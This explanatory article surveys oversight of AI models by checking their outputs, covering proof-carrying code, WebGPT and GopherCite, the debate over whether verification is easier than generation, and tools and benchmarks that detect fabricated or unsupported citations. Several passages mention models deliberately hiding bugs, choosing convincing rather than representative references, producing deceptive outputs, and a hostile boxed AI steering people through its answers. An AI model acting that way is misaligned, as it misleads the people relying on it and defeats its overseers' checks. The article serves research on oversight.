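# Checking the citations and mathematical proofs that AI models supply, as a way to oversee them

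## Overseeing a model by checking what it produces

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then answers questions and carries out tasks in writing. Its answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to read just as well, so anyone who relies on the answers, whether a user, an editor or a court, needs a way to tell which are right.

Output-side oversight means judging a model by checking what it produces, without inspecting its training, internals or reasoning. One way to do this is to ask the model for evidence along with its answer, such as a reference to a published work, a passage quoted from it, or a mathematical proof. An overseer can check this evidence without trusting the model, because whether a quotation appears in the named source or a proof is valid doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

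### Outputs and processes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), draws the distinction that underlies this approach, between two ways to evaluate whether the output of some process has a certain property. His example is evaluating whether a string theory textbook is broadly accurate and up to date. An output-focused evaluation means reading the book and trying to follow its claims. A process-focused evaluation means looking at factors such as the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Someone who knows no physics can only do the second, which is how most people come to trust most textbooks.

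People often mix checking an output with judging whoever produced it, without noticing. Carlsmith imagines a police investigator who hears a suspect, Bob, give a long and consistent account of the night of a murder. The investigator believes him partly because the account is consistent and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same account would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith's other example is a manager reviewing an employee's code. The review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but still miss a bug the employee has hidden on purpose, so the manager also relies on a judgement about the employee.

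Evidence that an AI model is honestly trying to do good work is harder to get than the same evidence about a colleague, so overseers can rely on it less and need outputs they can check separately. For example, if Bob says he visited a shop and the investigator confirms the visit from the shop's own records, Bob's skill at making things up matters much less.

### Proofs from an untrusted source

Computer scientists developed a version of this approach for ordinary software in the 1990s. Applications sometimes run much faster if the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the whole machine, runs a piece of their code directly, but there is no guarantee that the code is safe. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which the application delivers its code with a formal proof that the code is safe.

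Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), set out the method in detail. It goes in four steps:

1. The party that will run the code publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and states what must hold when the code starts and when it finishes.
2. The producer applies a fixed procedure to the code and gets a logical formula, the verification condition. If that formula is provable, the code obeys the policy.
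3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code.
4. The receiving party computes the formula again from the code it received, checks that the attached proof really proves it, and can then run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

The producer does all the hard work and may need intensive analysis or human help to find the proof. According to Necula, the receiver has to trust only a short checking program and its own safety policy. It doesn't need to know who wrote the code. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe.

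One of Necula's examples, a hand-written routine that adds up the integers in a list, also shows how narrow such a guarantee can be. The proof establishes that the routine reads only valid memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. The policy doesn't require that integer to be the correct sum, so a routine that always returned zero could pass the same check.

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, applies the idea to a machine far more intelligent than its overseers. Two characters argue about an AI that only answers questions. Alice keeps proposing tighter restrictions, such as a sealed chamber on the Moon or answers of only a few bits. Bob keeps finding ways a hostile system could still do harm, for instance by choosing its answers to steer what people do next. Alice finally proposes an AI that outputs proofs of theorems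 fixed in advance, written in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof, outputs a 1 or a 0, and is then destroyed with thermite. No person reads the proof. Bob concedes that this might work but doubts that anyone would have much use for it.

In this design, the AI's motives hardly matter. It may fail to supply a valid proof, but if the verifier is sound, even a hostile AI cannot get a false theorem accepted as proved.

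### Citations for human raters

Most questions can't be answered with a proof. In 2021, for example, OpenAI's researchers asked a model why people decided that certain words were "bad". The evidence for answers to questions like this has to come from documents. Companies made the first large attempts to get models to supply such evidence because they were training models on human ratings, and the raters couldn't tell whether the answers were true.

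In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, and quote passages, which the system stored with their page titles and domains. The model then wrote an answer from the passages it had collected. Raters compared around 21,500 pairs of answers with the references beside them. They preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers by people using the same browser. New raters, who saw the model's answers without references, preferred them 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit.

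Nakano and colleagues had their model supply references because it is easier to judge whether a given passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true, which can take expertise and hours of research. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, so raters agree with each other more often. The researchers acknowledged that their training rewarded the model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if those references didn't fairly represent the evidence. They also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on it too much.

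A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that divided the checking between software and people. When the model opened a quotation, the software allowed it to produce only text that appeared word for word in the retrieved document, which made misquotation impossible. Without that constraint, an early version of the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. People judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that all of it was true. Answers passed both tests 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on a set that called for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the pass rates on the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

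Menick and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be supported and plausible, but only 22.2% of the same answers to be true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation was accurate, and raters marked the answer as supported. Part of the problem is that the model must support its answer with a quotation, which it can't do for the true answer if no web page states that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow.

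Both systems were built on models that are now many generations old, GPT-3 and, for GopherCite, Gopher, so their percentages are no guide to how current models perform. The natural way to check a citation is still to find the quoted words in the source and then judge whether they support the claim. As Menick and colleagues stated at the outset, a supporting quotation need not be the reason the model gave its answer, and that limit still applies.

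### Is checking easier than producing?

Overseeing a model this way depends on checking an output being easier than producing it. Necula wrote cautiously that proof checking "is believed to be much easier than proof generation". If checking an output took as much work and skill as making it, an overseer would gain little by delegating the job.

The clearest case for the premise comes from the theory of computation. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with a certificate that a program can check quickly. One such problem is whether a hundred switches can be set to meet every condition on a long list. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible settings, far too many to try one by one, but anyone given a setting that works can confirm it by going through the list once. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly by any method, but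 this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argued that checking work is easier than producing it in fields far beyond mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. His best example with numbers is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Separate committees still made the same decision on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because committees that reject most submissions will agree on many of them by chance, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike also listed exceptions, including nutritional supplements, which buyers can't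 test without a laboratory, and cryptography, which exists because some things are easy to make and hard to recognise.

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased sample. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking can be easier than producing for such problems. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample. It is trivial to write a computer program that eventually halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

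The best reply to the post is that the overseer doesn't have to accept every program. The producer claims that the program halts, so the producer should support that claim. If the program comes without a proof, or with one that is too hard to follow, the overseer can reject it and ask for another program. Many programs halt for obvious reasons, such as having no loops, and the producer can write one of those. Another commenter's example, a number that is the product of exactly two primes, is similar. Such numbers are easy to make but, when large, very hard to recognise. The producer knows the two primes, however, and can supply them, so the overseer can check the number with one multiplication and two quick primality tests.

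A more technical reply generalizes this. Suppose a method *A* finds proofs for some problem whenever they exist. Define a new proof system in which every proof is blank and the checker runs *A* itself. Checking in the new system takes no more computation than finding a proof did in the old one. So if the overseer may choose the form of the evidence, checking a "yes" answer never has to be harder than producing it, and for some problems it is probably far easier.

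That answers the halting example, but not some of Wentworth's other arguments. In the discussion, he turned to adversaries and to claims about all possible inputs. If someone points out a security hole in a program, a second person can usually confirm it quickly, but confirming that the program has no holes requires ruling out every place where one might be. Similarly, a reader can establish in minutes that a quotation is false, but may never establish that a survey has left out nothing important. Leike, too, granted that an output designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an innocent one. He added that if suspect code isn't safe to run, rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the flaw.

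How people expect AI to go depends a good deal on how easy they think it is to check work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to this question, because if checking is generally easy, then delegating work, including to AI systems, is generally workable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much of alignment research is hard to check. It consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so errors would go unnoticed even if no model were trying to hide them. Carlsmith is more hopeful about work that people can test by experiment or formal methods than about work they have to judge by thinking it over. The safest version of the premise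 is that checking is easier when the producer has to supply evidence in a form that the overseer chose because it is easy to check.

### Two ways for a check to go wrong

Even an easy check makes mistakes, and they come in two kinds. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes something that is wrong. A false rejection occurs when a check fails something that is right. Suppose a program checks 1,000 references, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, with these invented results:

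| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that the check accepts, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false rejection rate is the share of right items that it rejects, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, since a program that accepts everything makes no false rejections and one that rejects everything makes no false acceptances.

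Someone who uses the program usually wants to know what share of the references that passed are wrong. That share depends on how many of the references it is given are wrong, as well as on how well the program checks them. In the table, 10 of the 865 that passed are wrong, a little over 1%. If half of the 1,000 references had been wrong, the same program with the same two rates would have passed 475 good ones and 50 bad ones, and almost 10% of those that passed would be wrong.

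How well a check works also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If each wrong answer independently has a 10% chance of passing, and a model submits ten wrong answers, the probability that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Selecting from many attempts is routine. The best WebGPT model generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by a second model trained to predict the raters' preferences.

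### What each kind of evidence asks of a checker

A reference needs two separate checks. The first is whether the cited work exists, since models sometimes fabricate references with plausible authors and titles. A program with access to good catalogues can do most of this checking. The second, the support check, is whether the work supports the claim it is cited for, which requires a person or a machine to read the work and understand both it and the text that cites it. A claim can still be false when its reference passes both checks, because published sources contain errors and advertising slogans.

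An informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical language for human readers, has to be checked by someone who can follow the argument and fill in the steps the writer left out. A single wrong step can invalidate the proof, even if the rest is correct. Carlsmith thinks people have historically been fairly good at judging whether a piece of mathematics is correct. But Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, expects that expert review alone won't keep up as models produce more arguments that most readers can't follow. The alternative is to have a model grader, a language model that judges the proof, but then the overseer has a second model to worry about.

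When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so a person has to check almost none of the argument. Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof runs to hundreds of pages but whose statement fits on a line. With a proof in Lean, a person would need to confirm only that the formal statement, with its definitions and assumptions, means the same as the theorem. This takes far less reading, but it is easy to get wrong, and Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

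## Checking that a cited source exists

A program can check that a cited work exists by looking it up in public databases of published work. The lookup usually takes seconds and can also show whether the reference describes the work correctly.

### The lookup, step by step

Checkers differ in their details, but most go through the same six steps:

1. Extract the list of references from the document. This is easy if the author's source files are available. PDF files are harder, and checkers use a parser such as GROBID to recover the list from them.
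2. Split each reference into authors, title, venue (the journal, conference or publisher), year and identifier. Common identifiers are the DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for a work, and the number that the preprint archive arXiv gives each paper.
3. Follow the identifier, if there is one, and see which work it leads to.
4. Search several databases for the title and authors. According to Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, Crossref holds publishers' records of over 140 million works and Semantic Scholar indexes over 200 million papers. OpenAlex combines records from Crossref, arXiv and other collections.
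5. Compare each field with the closest record, allowing for differences in spelling and abbreviation.
6. Return a verdict: "found", "mismatch" (a real work with wrong details) or "not found".

Step 5 is hard to get right, because the checker has to forgive harmless differences and still catch real errors. CheckIfExist, Abbonato's free web tool, counts the single-character changes that would turn one title into the other:

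similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives the example of a reference to "Attention Is All You Want", when the real paper is "Attention Is All You Need". Changing 4 of the 21 letters corrects the title, so the two titles are 81% similar.

The checker CiteAnchor (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) counts shared words instead. It would score the same pair at 80%, since four of the five words agree. But it also gave 80% to a reference that only added the subtitle "Challenges and opportunities" to a real paper's title, so no threshold on this score can fail the wrong title and pass the harmless one. CiteAnchor therefore also measures how much of the shorter title appears in the longer one, which is 80% for the wrong title and 100% for the one with the added subtitle. It leaves borderline cases to a language model.

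The checker then has to combine the fields. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) test a checker, on the website AtomGPT, that rates the similarity of title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and takes an average weighted 60% to the title, 25% to the authors and 15% to the journal. It labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60.

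CiteAnchor marks each field of a reference as a match, a conflict or missing, instead of averaging across fields. A confirmed conflict in the authors fails the reference, however well the title matches. If the database record leaves a field blank, that field counts as missing rather than as a conflict. Databases that gather records from elsewhere often have incomplete author lists, so CiteAnchor counts extra names in a reference as an error only if two independent records lack them.

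### Kinds of faulty reference

Some faulty references name works that don't exist, and others get the details of a real work wrong. Kim and colleagues distinguish 14 types of fault. These are the main ones, with the step that exposes each:

| Fault | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The whole work is invented, though every field looks plausible | A search of several databases finds nothing |
| The identifier leads nowhere | Following the identifier |
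| The identifier leads to a different paper | Comparing the title with the record it leads to |
| Real authors, invented title | A title search |
| Real title, wrong authors | Comparing the full author list |
| Title wrong by a word or two | A strict title comparison |
| Real paper, wrong venue, or a preprint cited as if a conference had published it | Comparing the venue with publication records |

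A working identifier can make an invented reference look real. Tong and colleagues examined 39 references that had an arXiv number but couldn't be traced to any single source. In 35 of them, the number was valid but led to a paper with a different title from the one cited.

Estimates of which faults are most common depend on who collected the references. Of 72 faulty references that Kim and colleagues took from published audits, 40 were to entirely invented works and only 3 had a real title with the wrong authors. Tong and colleagues traced 252 of 423 faulty references from another collection, about 60%, to a real work. In 185 of those 252, the only error was in the authors.

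The difference is partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) count a reference as hallucinated only if no such paper can be found or at least two key details, such as title and authors, are wrong. A real title with the wrong authors therefore wouldn't count. Kim and colleagues found that the definition also affects which checker performs best. A different one came first when they counted it as a checker's error to flag a real work for a wrong venue or an incomplete author list.

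Someone overseeing a model will usually want to know about both invented papers and real papers cited with garbled author names, but treat them differently. An invented paper offers no evidence, whereas a reader can still find and read a real paper if its author names are garbled.

### A real title with the wrong authors

One of Tong and colleagues' examples is a reference to ATOM3D, a collection of machine-learning tasks about molecules. The reference gives the correct title, ten authors, the NeurIPS conference and the year 2021, but no identifier.

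The reference splits into fields without trouble, and the conference name marks it as a paper, so the checker searches the scholarly databases. The reference has no identifier, so the checker searches by title and finds a 2020 arXiv record with the same title and 13 authors. The one-year difference is acceptable because papers often appear as preprints before a conference publishes them. But only three of the ten cited authors are on the record, and the record's list is complete, so a shortened list can't explain the other seven. CiteAnchor gives the verdict "mismatch" and returns the real paper with its correct authors.

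Three other methods using the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted this reference. One attributed the discrepancy to shortened or differing records. The other two wrongly reported that the authors matched.

A weighted average could also accept this citation. With AtomGPT's weights, the perfect title adds 60 points and the three correct authors out of ten add 7.5. A matching venue would add the last 15, for a total of 82.5, which counts as "verified". A checker that averages the fields should therefore have a separate rule so that a matching title can't make up for wrong authors.

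### Why "not found" does not mean "fabricated"

Many references that a program can't find are real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of references from several large archives and matched 95.1% of them. They checked many of the failures by hand and found that, most often, either the source wasn't an academic work or the software had extracted the title badly. They then searched Google Scholar for the remainder. They estimated the number of fabrications from how far the share of unmatched references had risen since language models came into use, without labelling individual references as fabricated.

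Gaps in the databases cause many of the other failures. Crossref can lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps by looking up the same references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. When they flagged a reference if any one of the three had no match, they wrongly flagged 73% of the real papers. When they required all three to have no match, they wrongly flagged only 5%, but they caught just 25% of the faulty references because many of those had the title of a real paper. A checker therefore needs to look for contradictions between fields as well as for missing works.

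A program will also report real papers as missing if it treats a refused request as an empty result. During these tests, Semantic Scholar refused the researchers' requests, and OpenAlex had begun to require an access key.

Some kinds of source are especially likely to go missing:

- Books, book chapters and websites. Kim and colleagues left these out of a collection of references written by ChatGPT, where they made up about a third, because the databases behind the checkers can't resolve them. CiteAnchor searches Google Books for books. For web pages it visits the cited address, or an archived copy if the page has gone.
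- Very recent papers. Databases take time to add them, and language models that answer from memory may never have seen them. GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected 41% of real papers from 2021–2023 and 76% of those from 2024–2025. Most of the models tested rejected nearly every biomedical paper from 2026, usually on the ground that the date was in the future.
- Works in other languages. Abbonato notes that OpenAlex covers these better than the other databases, though the quality of its records varies. Accents and different ways of writing Asian names in the Latin alphabet can also make a correct author list look wrong. The main HALLMARK tests use English-language references from machine learning, so the error rates may be higher elsewhere.

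Searching more widely brings the opposite risk, because a reference that many people have copied can look real. In another of Tong and colleagues' examples, the cited arXiv number belonged to a different paper and no database held the title, but web pages repeated the reference, and the same three methods accepted it. A web page that only cites a work is not evidence that the work exists. On the same principle, Sakai and colleagues count a paper as not found if a search returns only the document that cites it.

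A person has to settle the doubtful cases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, began with 904 suspect references and removed those with a credible publication record. A second reviewer then searched for the others in databases, on publishers' pages and on the open web. The auditors called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and they could show that some of its details were fabricated.

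### How often checkers err

HALLMARK is a benchmark for comparing systems that check citations. It contains 2,526 references, some real and some faulty. The real ones come mostly from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty ones by altering real references or having a model invent new ones, and added 108 that had appeared in real papers. They gave every language model the same instructions and asked it to judge each reference from memory in a single call. They also tested models allowed up to five database lookups per reference, and rule-based programs that use no language model.

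These are some of the results on one part of the benchmark, with 606 faulty references and 513 real ones:

| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Following the DOI only | 78% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 52% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 8% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 16% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 9% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 3% | 48% |
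| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 18% | 5% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with lookups | 1% | 4% |

Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more faulty references, but it still rejected almost half of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. The combination in the last row avoids this because the rule-based program decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones, about a fifth, to the model. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they present the last two rows as a best case.

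Even low false rejection rates produce many false alarms when faulty references are rare. If 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 18 of them, along with about 158 of the 980 good ones. Only one in ten of its flags would be right, compared with about one in three for the combined checker. A pass would be much stronger evidence, since only about 2 of the 824 references that Sonnet passed would be faulty. If 20% of the references were faulty instead, nearly 60% of Sonnet's flags would be right.

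The rates aren't stable either. Rewording the instructions changed GPT-5.1's false rejection rate by 37 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 caught 78% of the faulty references in May 2026 and 92% in September, with the same model name, instructions and settings. A hosted model used for this work therefore needs retesting from time to time on references already known to be correct or faulty.

HALLMARK's references are already divided into fields. Real reference lists are messier, and Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *CiteAudit* how much difference that can make. They built one test set from 3,586 real references and 2,500 artificially altered or invented ones, and another from references in actual papers, 2,889 correct and 467 faulty.

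In their own checker, one model extracts the references from the PDF, and the system looks for each one among those it has already verified. If a reference isn't there, a program searches Google and collects the text of the top results, and a second model checks whether this text matches the reference. If it doesn't, a slower program fetches records from Google Scholar, publishers and archives, and the second model checks again.

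Shi and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged references that really are faulty, and recall, the share of faulty references that a checker flags:

| Checker | Artificial faults: precision / recall | Actual papers: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95% / 97% | 75% / 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 91% | 21% / 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% / 75% | 46% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% / 99% | 32% / 75% |
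| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 74% / 72% | 20% / 72% |

GPT-5.2 rejected none of the correct references in the artificial set but 48% of those from actual papers. Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial faults are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both sets. But GPTZero also rejected 17% of the correct references in the artificial set and 47% in the other, which their comparison omits. A checker that does well on clean references may therefore raise many false alarms on real documents. The researchers also found that general-purpose models didn't reliably search when told to, and that users couldn't see where the models' evidence came from.

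CiteAudit's results depend on the model it uses. When Tong and colleagues reran it on references from real papers, replacing the original Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna, its recall fell from 95% to 77%. With a smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, recall was 48%. CiteAnchor did better with both models, reaching 88% precision and 81% recall with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Much of CiteAnchor's advantage seems to come from checking the fields separately. When the researchers gave the model the same records but had it decide everything in one step, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.84 to 0.64.

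In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five freely available tools on three documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and found problems with 33.

| Tool | Faulty references missed (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

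Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the good references, and RefChecker, which missed the fewest faulty ones, flagged half of the good ones. The trial can't be used to rank the tools, because it is small and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. It is still useful evidence about CheckIfExist, which Abbonato had published without any test of its accuracy. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to errors in reading PDFs, thin database coverage and limits on database access, and they recommend checking every flag by hand.

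### What each kind of tool misses

A program that checks references only by following their DOIs can catch dead links but little else. It will miss an invented reference that has no DOI or, unless it also compares titles, one whose DOI leads to the wrong paper.

Language models working from memory are good at spotting placeholder authors such as "John Doe" and conferences that don't exist. They are worse at spotting small changes to a real reference. GPT-5.1 caught 45% of swapped author lists and 58% of titles that were wrong by a word or two. Kim and colleagues also tried four models on ChatGPT's references, which Walters and Wilder had checked by hand in 2023. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 caught 96% of the invented articles but no more than a quarter of the real articles with wrong authors, of which there were only 12. References written by GPT-4 were harder to check than those by the older GPT-3.5,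 because GPT-4 invented fewer works and made subtler errors in real ones. If later models continue that trend, checking a reference's details will matter more than checking that its title exists.

Title searches are weak at catching fabricated references with plausible titles. Neralla and colleagues gave the AtomGPT checker 100 fabricated references. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". The 28 partial cases had an average title similarity of 94 out of 100 but an average author similarity of only 8, so the mismatched author names were the main sign of fabrication. Because every reference was fake, the test could not measure how often the checker rejects real ones. The test may also overstate the tool's accuracy, because the tool gives a reference a score of zero when Semantic Scholar fails to respond.

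Rule-based programs that compare all the fields do well on authors and titles but are weaker on venues. bibtex-updater caught 98% of swapped author lists, but only 45% of wrong venues and 22% of author lists with names left out. It was also less useful outside machine learning. On biomedical papers it gave no verdict for 71% of the real references, although a language model added as a second stage supplied the missing verdicts. HalluCiteChecker's three databases cover mainly computer science and preprints, which may help explain why it missed so many faulty references in Badalova and Mayr's trial.

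### Time, cost and choosing a checker

These checkers are all cheap to run. Kim and colleagues estimate that a language model working from memory costs $0.17 to $5 per thousand references and typically takes 1 to 19 seconds for each. Adding lookups raises the cost to about $3 to $13 per thousand. bibtex-updater has no model fees and takes about 2.4 seconds per reference, so eight copies running in parallel could check half a million references in roughly 42 hours. CiteAudit takes about 11 seconds for ten references.

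Paid web searches can cost more than running the language model. CiteAnchor therefore searches saved records and scholarly databases first, and uses a paid search only if it finds no plausible match there, which happened for 13% of references. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, CiteAnchor checked 3,356 references for about $12, compared with $36 for CiteAudit using the same model.

The larger burden is the time people spend on flagged references, which is why Kim and colleagues emphasize false rejections. They recommend a checker with a low false rejection rate when faults are rare and reviewers are short of time. When faults are common, or missing one would have serious consequences, they recommend a checker that catches more, with a person sorting out the false alarms. For papers from the past 12 months, they consider none of the tools they tested reliable unless the instructions state the date when the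 model's training data ends. Even then, some models give no verdict on most references.

An overseer who receives references directly from a model can also require a working identifier or link for every reference and send back any that lack one. This would reject some real works, since only 46% of HALLMARK's real references include a DOI. But rejecting a real work does little harm if the model can supply the missing link or cite another source.

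## Checking that the source supports the claim

A model can cite a real paper, and get every detail of the citation right, for a claim that the paper doesn't make. A support check looks for this error by comparing the claim with the text of the source. Much of the recent evidence concerns research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations.

### The check, step by step

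1. Split the text into claims that could each be right or wrong separately. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, give the example of a sentence about how many people with a certain genetic variant develop iron overload disease, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women. It contains two claims, and a source could support one but not the other.
2. Pair each claim with its citations. This can be ambiguous, because a citation at the end of a paragraph may cover one sentence or all of them.
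3. Obtain the full text of each source.
4. Find the passages that bear on the claim, including any that limit or contradict it.
5. Judge how far those passages support the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a drug halved deaths among patients over 65. These invented findings would lead to different verdicts:

| What the checker finds in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Deaths fell by half among patients over 65 | Full support |
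| Deaths fell by half among patients aged 65 to 75 | Partial support |
| The source describes the drug but reports no deaths | No support |
| Deaths among patients over 65 did not fall | Contrary |
| The checker cannot get the source | Unresolved |

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, has similar rules for its automated judge. A source that supports only one component of a claim counts as partial support. A source that the judge couldn't obtain doesn't count as a contradiction, and neither does a different result obtained under different conditions. The judge also has to assess separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. A better source found later can show that the claim is true, but the original citation still doesn't support it.

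Sadeghi and Khajavi, in *Lab Notes*, describe CiteVerify, a checker that is meant to save time on steps 3 and 4. It first compares the claim with the paper's abstract, and retrieves the full text only if the abstract isn't enough to judge the claim. In one test on 46 physics reports, it judged 4,611 pairs of claims and citations in an average of 4.8 seconds each, and the abstract was enough for most of them. The risk is that an abstract may state a finding without the conditions that appear later in the paper.

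Many of the faults that CiteVerify found were subtle. Some papers supported a narrower claim than the one in the report, and others gave only background for a prediction that the report presented as the papers' own finding. In one kind of error, the report stated that a numerical limit was missing from the literature when the cited paper contained it.

### What a program can settle alone

If a claim contains a quotation, a program can search the source for the exact words. It should first standardize spacing, hyphens, line breaks and quotation marks, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF. The search catches invented and altered quotations, including misquoted court rulings.

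Exact matching can also catch mistakes by an automated judge. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) have a language model act as the judge and copy the passages that support a sentence. A program checks that each passage appears word for word in the material, and the model then decides whether the passages together support the whole sentence. If either test fails, the model tries again. The judge therefore can't base its verdict on a passage it made up, but it can still misread a real one.

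An accurate quotation can mislead if it leaves out context. Hirsch and colleagues took passages that two research agents had copied from web pages and tested whether the full page supported each passage when read on its own. The test was failed by 3.8% of the passages from AI-Q and 6.4% of those from MS-Agent.

A journal that retracts a paper usually leaves it online with the same title and DOI, so the citation will still pass an existence check. A program can also check for retractions by looking up the DOI in the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes for free, and flagging any match. Someone then has to read the retraction notice, because journals sometimes retract papers for reasons that don't affect the cited finding, such as duplicate publication. Finding no match doesn't show that a paper is sound, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

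The rest of the check needs judgement. A program can find the number 28.4 in a source, but deciding whether the number refers to the same people, disease and period as the claim requires understanding the text.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually summarise support checks with two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

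Here is an invented answer with 10 claims and 12 citations:

| Claims | Citations | What the checker finds | Claims supported | Citations that support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Each source supports the whole claim | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | Each source supports half, and together they cover the claim | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | One source supports half, the other is irrelevant | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Neither source supports the claim | 0 | 0 |
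| 1 | 0 | The claim has no citation | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | **12** | | **7** | **9** |

Recall is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and precision is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

Both figures depend on the counting rules. If the checker ignored the claim without a citation, recall would rise to 7 out of 9, or 78%. If it counted only citations that support the whole claim by themselves, precision would fall to 6 out of 12, or 50%.

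*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, has rules for both recall and precision. For recall, a model first decides whether a sentence without a citation needs one. Introductory phrases and transitions don't, but numbers, comparisons and experimental results do, and they score zero without one. For precision, a citation counts if the source supports some of the statement's key points, which is the lenient rule in the table above.

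A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it writes a page of claims with only one citation, and that citation supports its claim but the other claims have no support, its precision is 100% and its recall is close to zero.

### How often sources support what models write

Current systems mostly cite pages that exist and are on the right topic, but those pages support the claims much less often. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on questions from a set of 130. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the claim's topic. The share of citations that passed a fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

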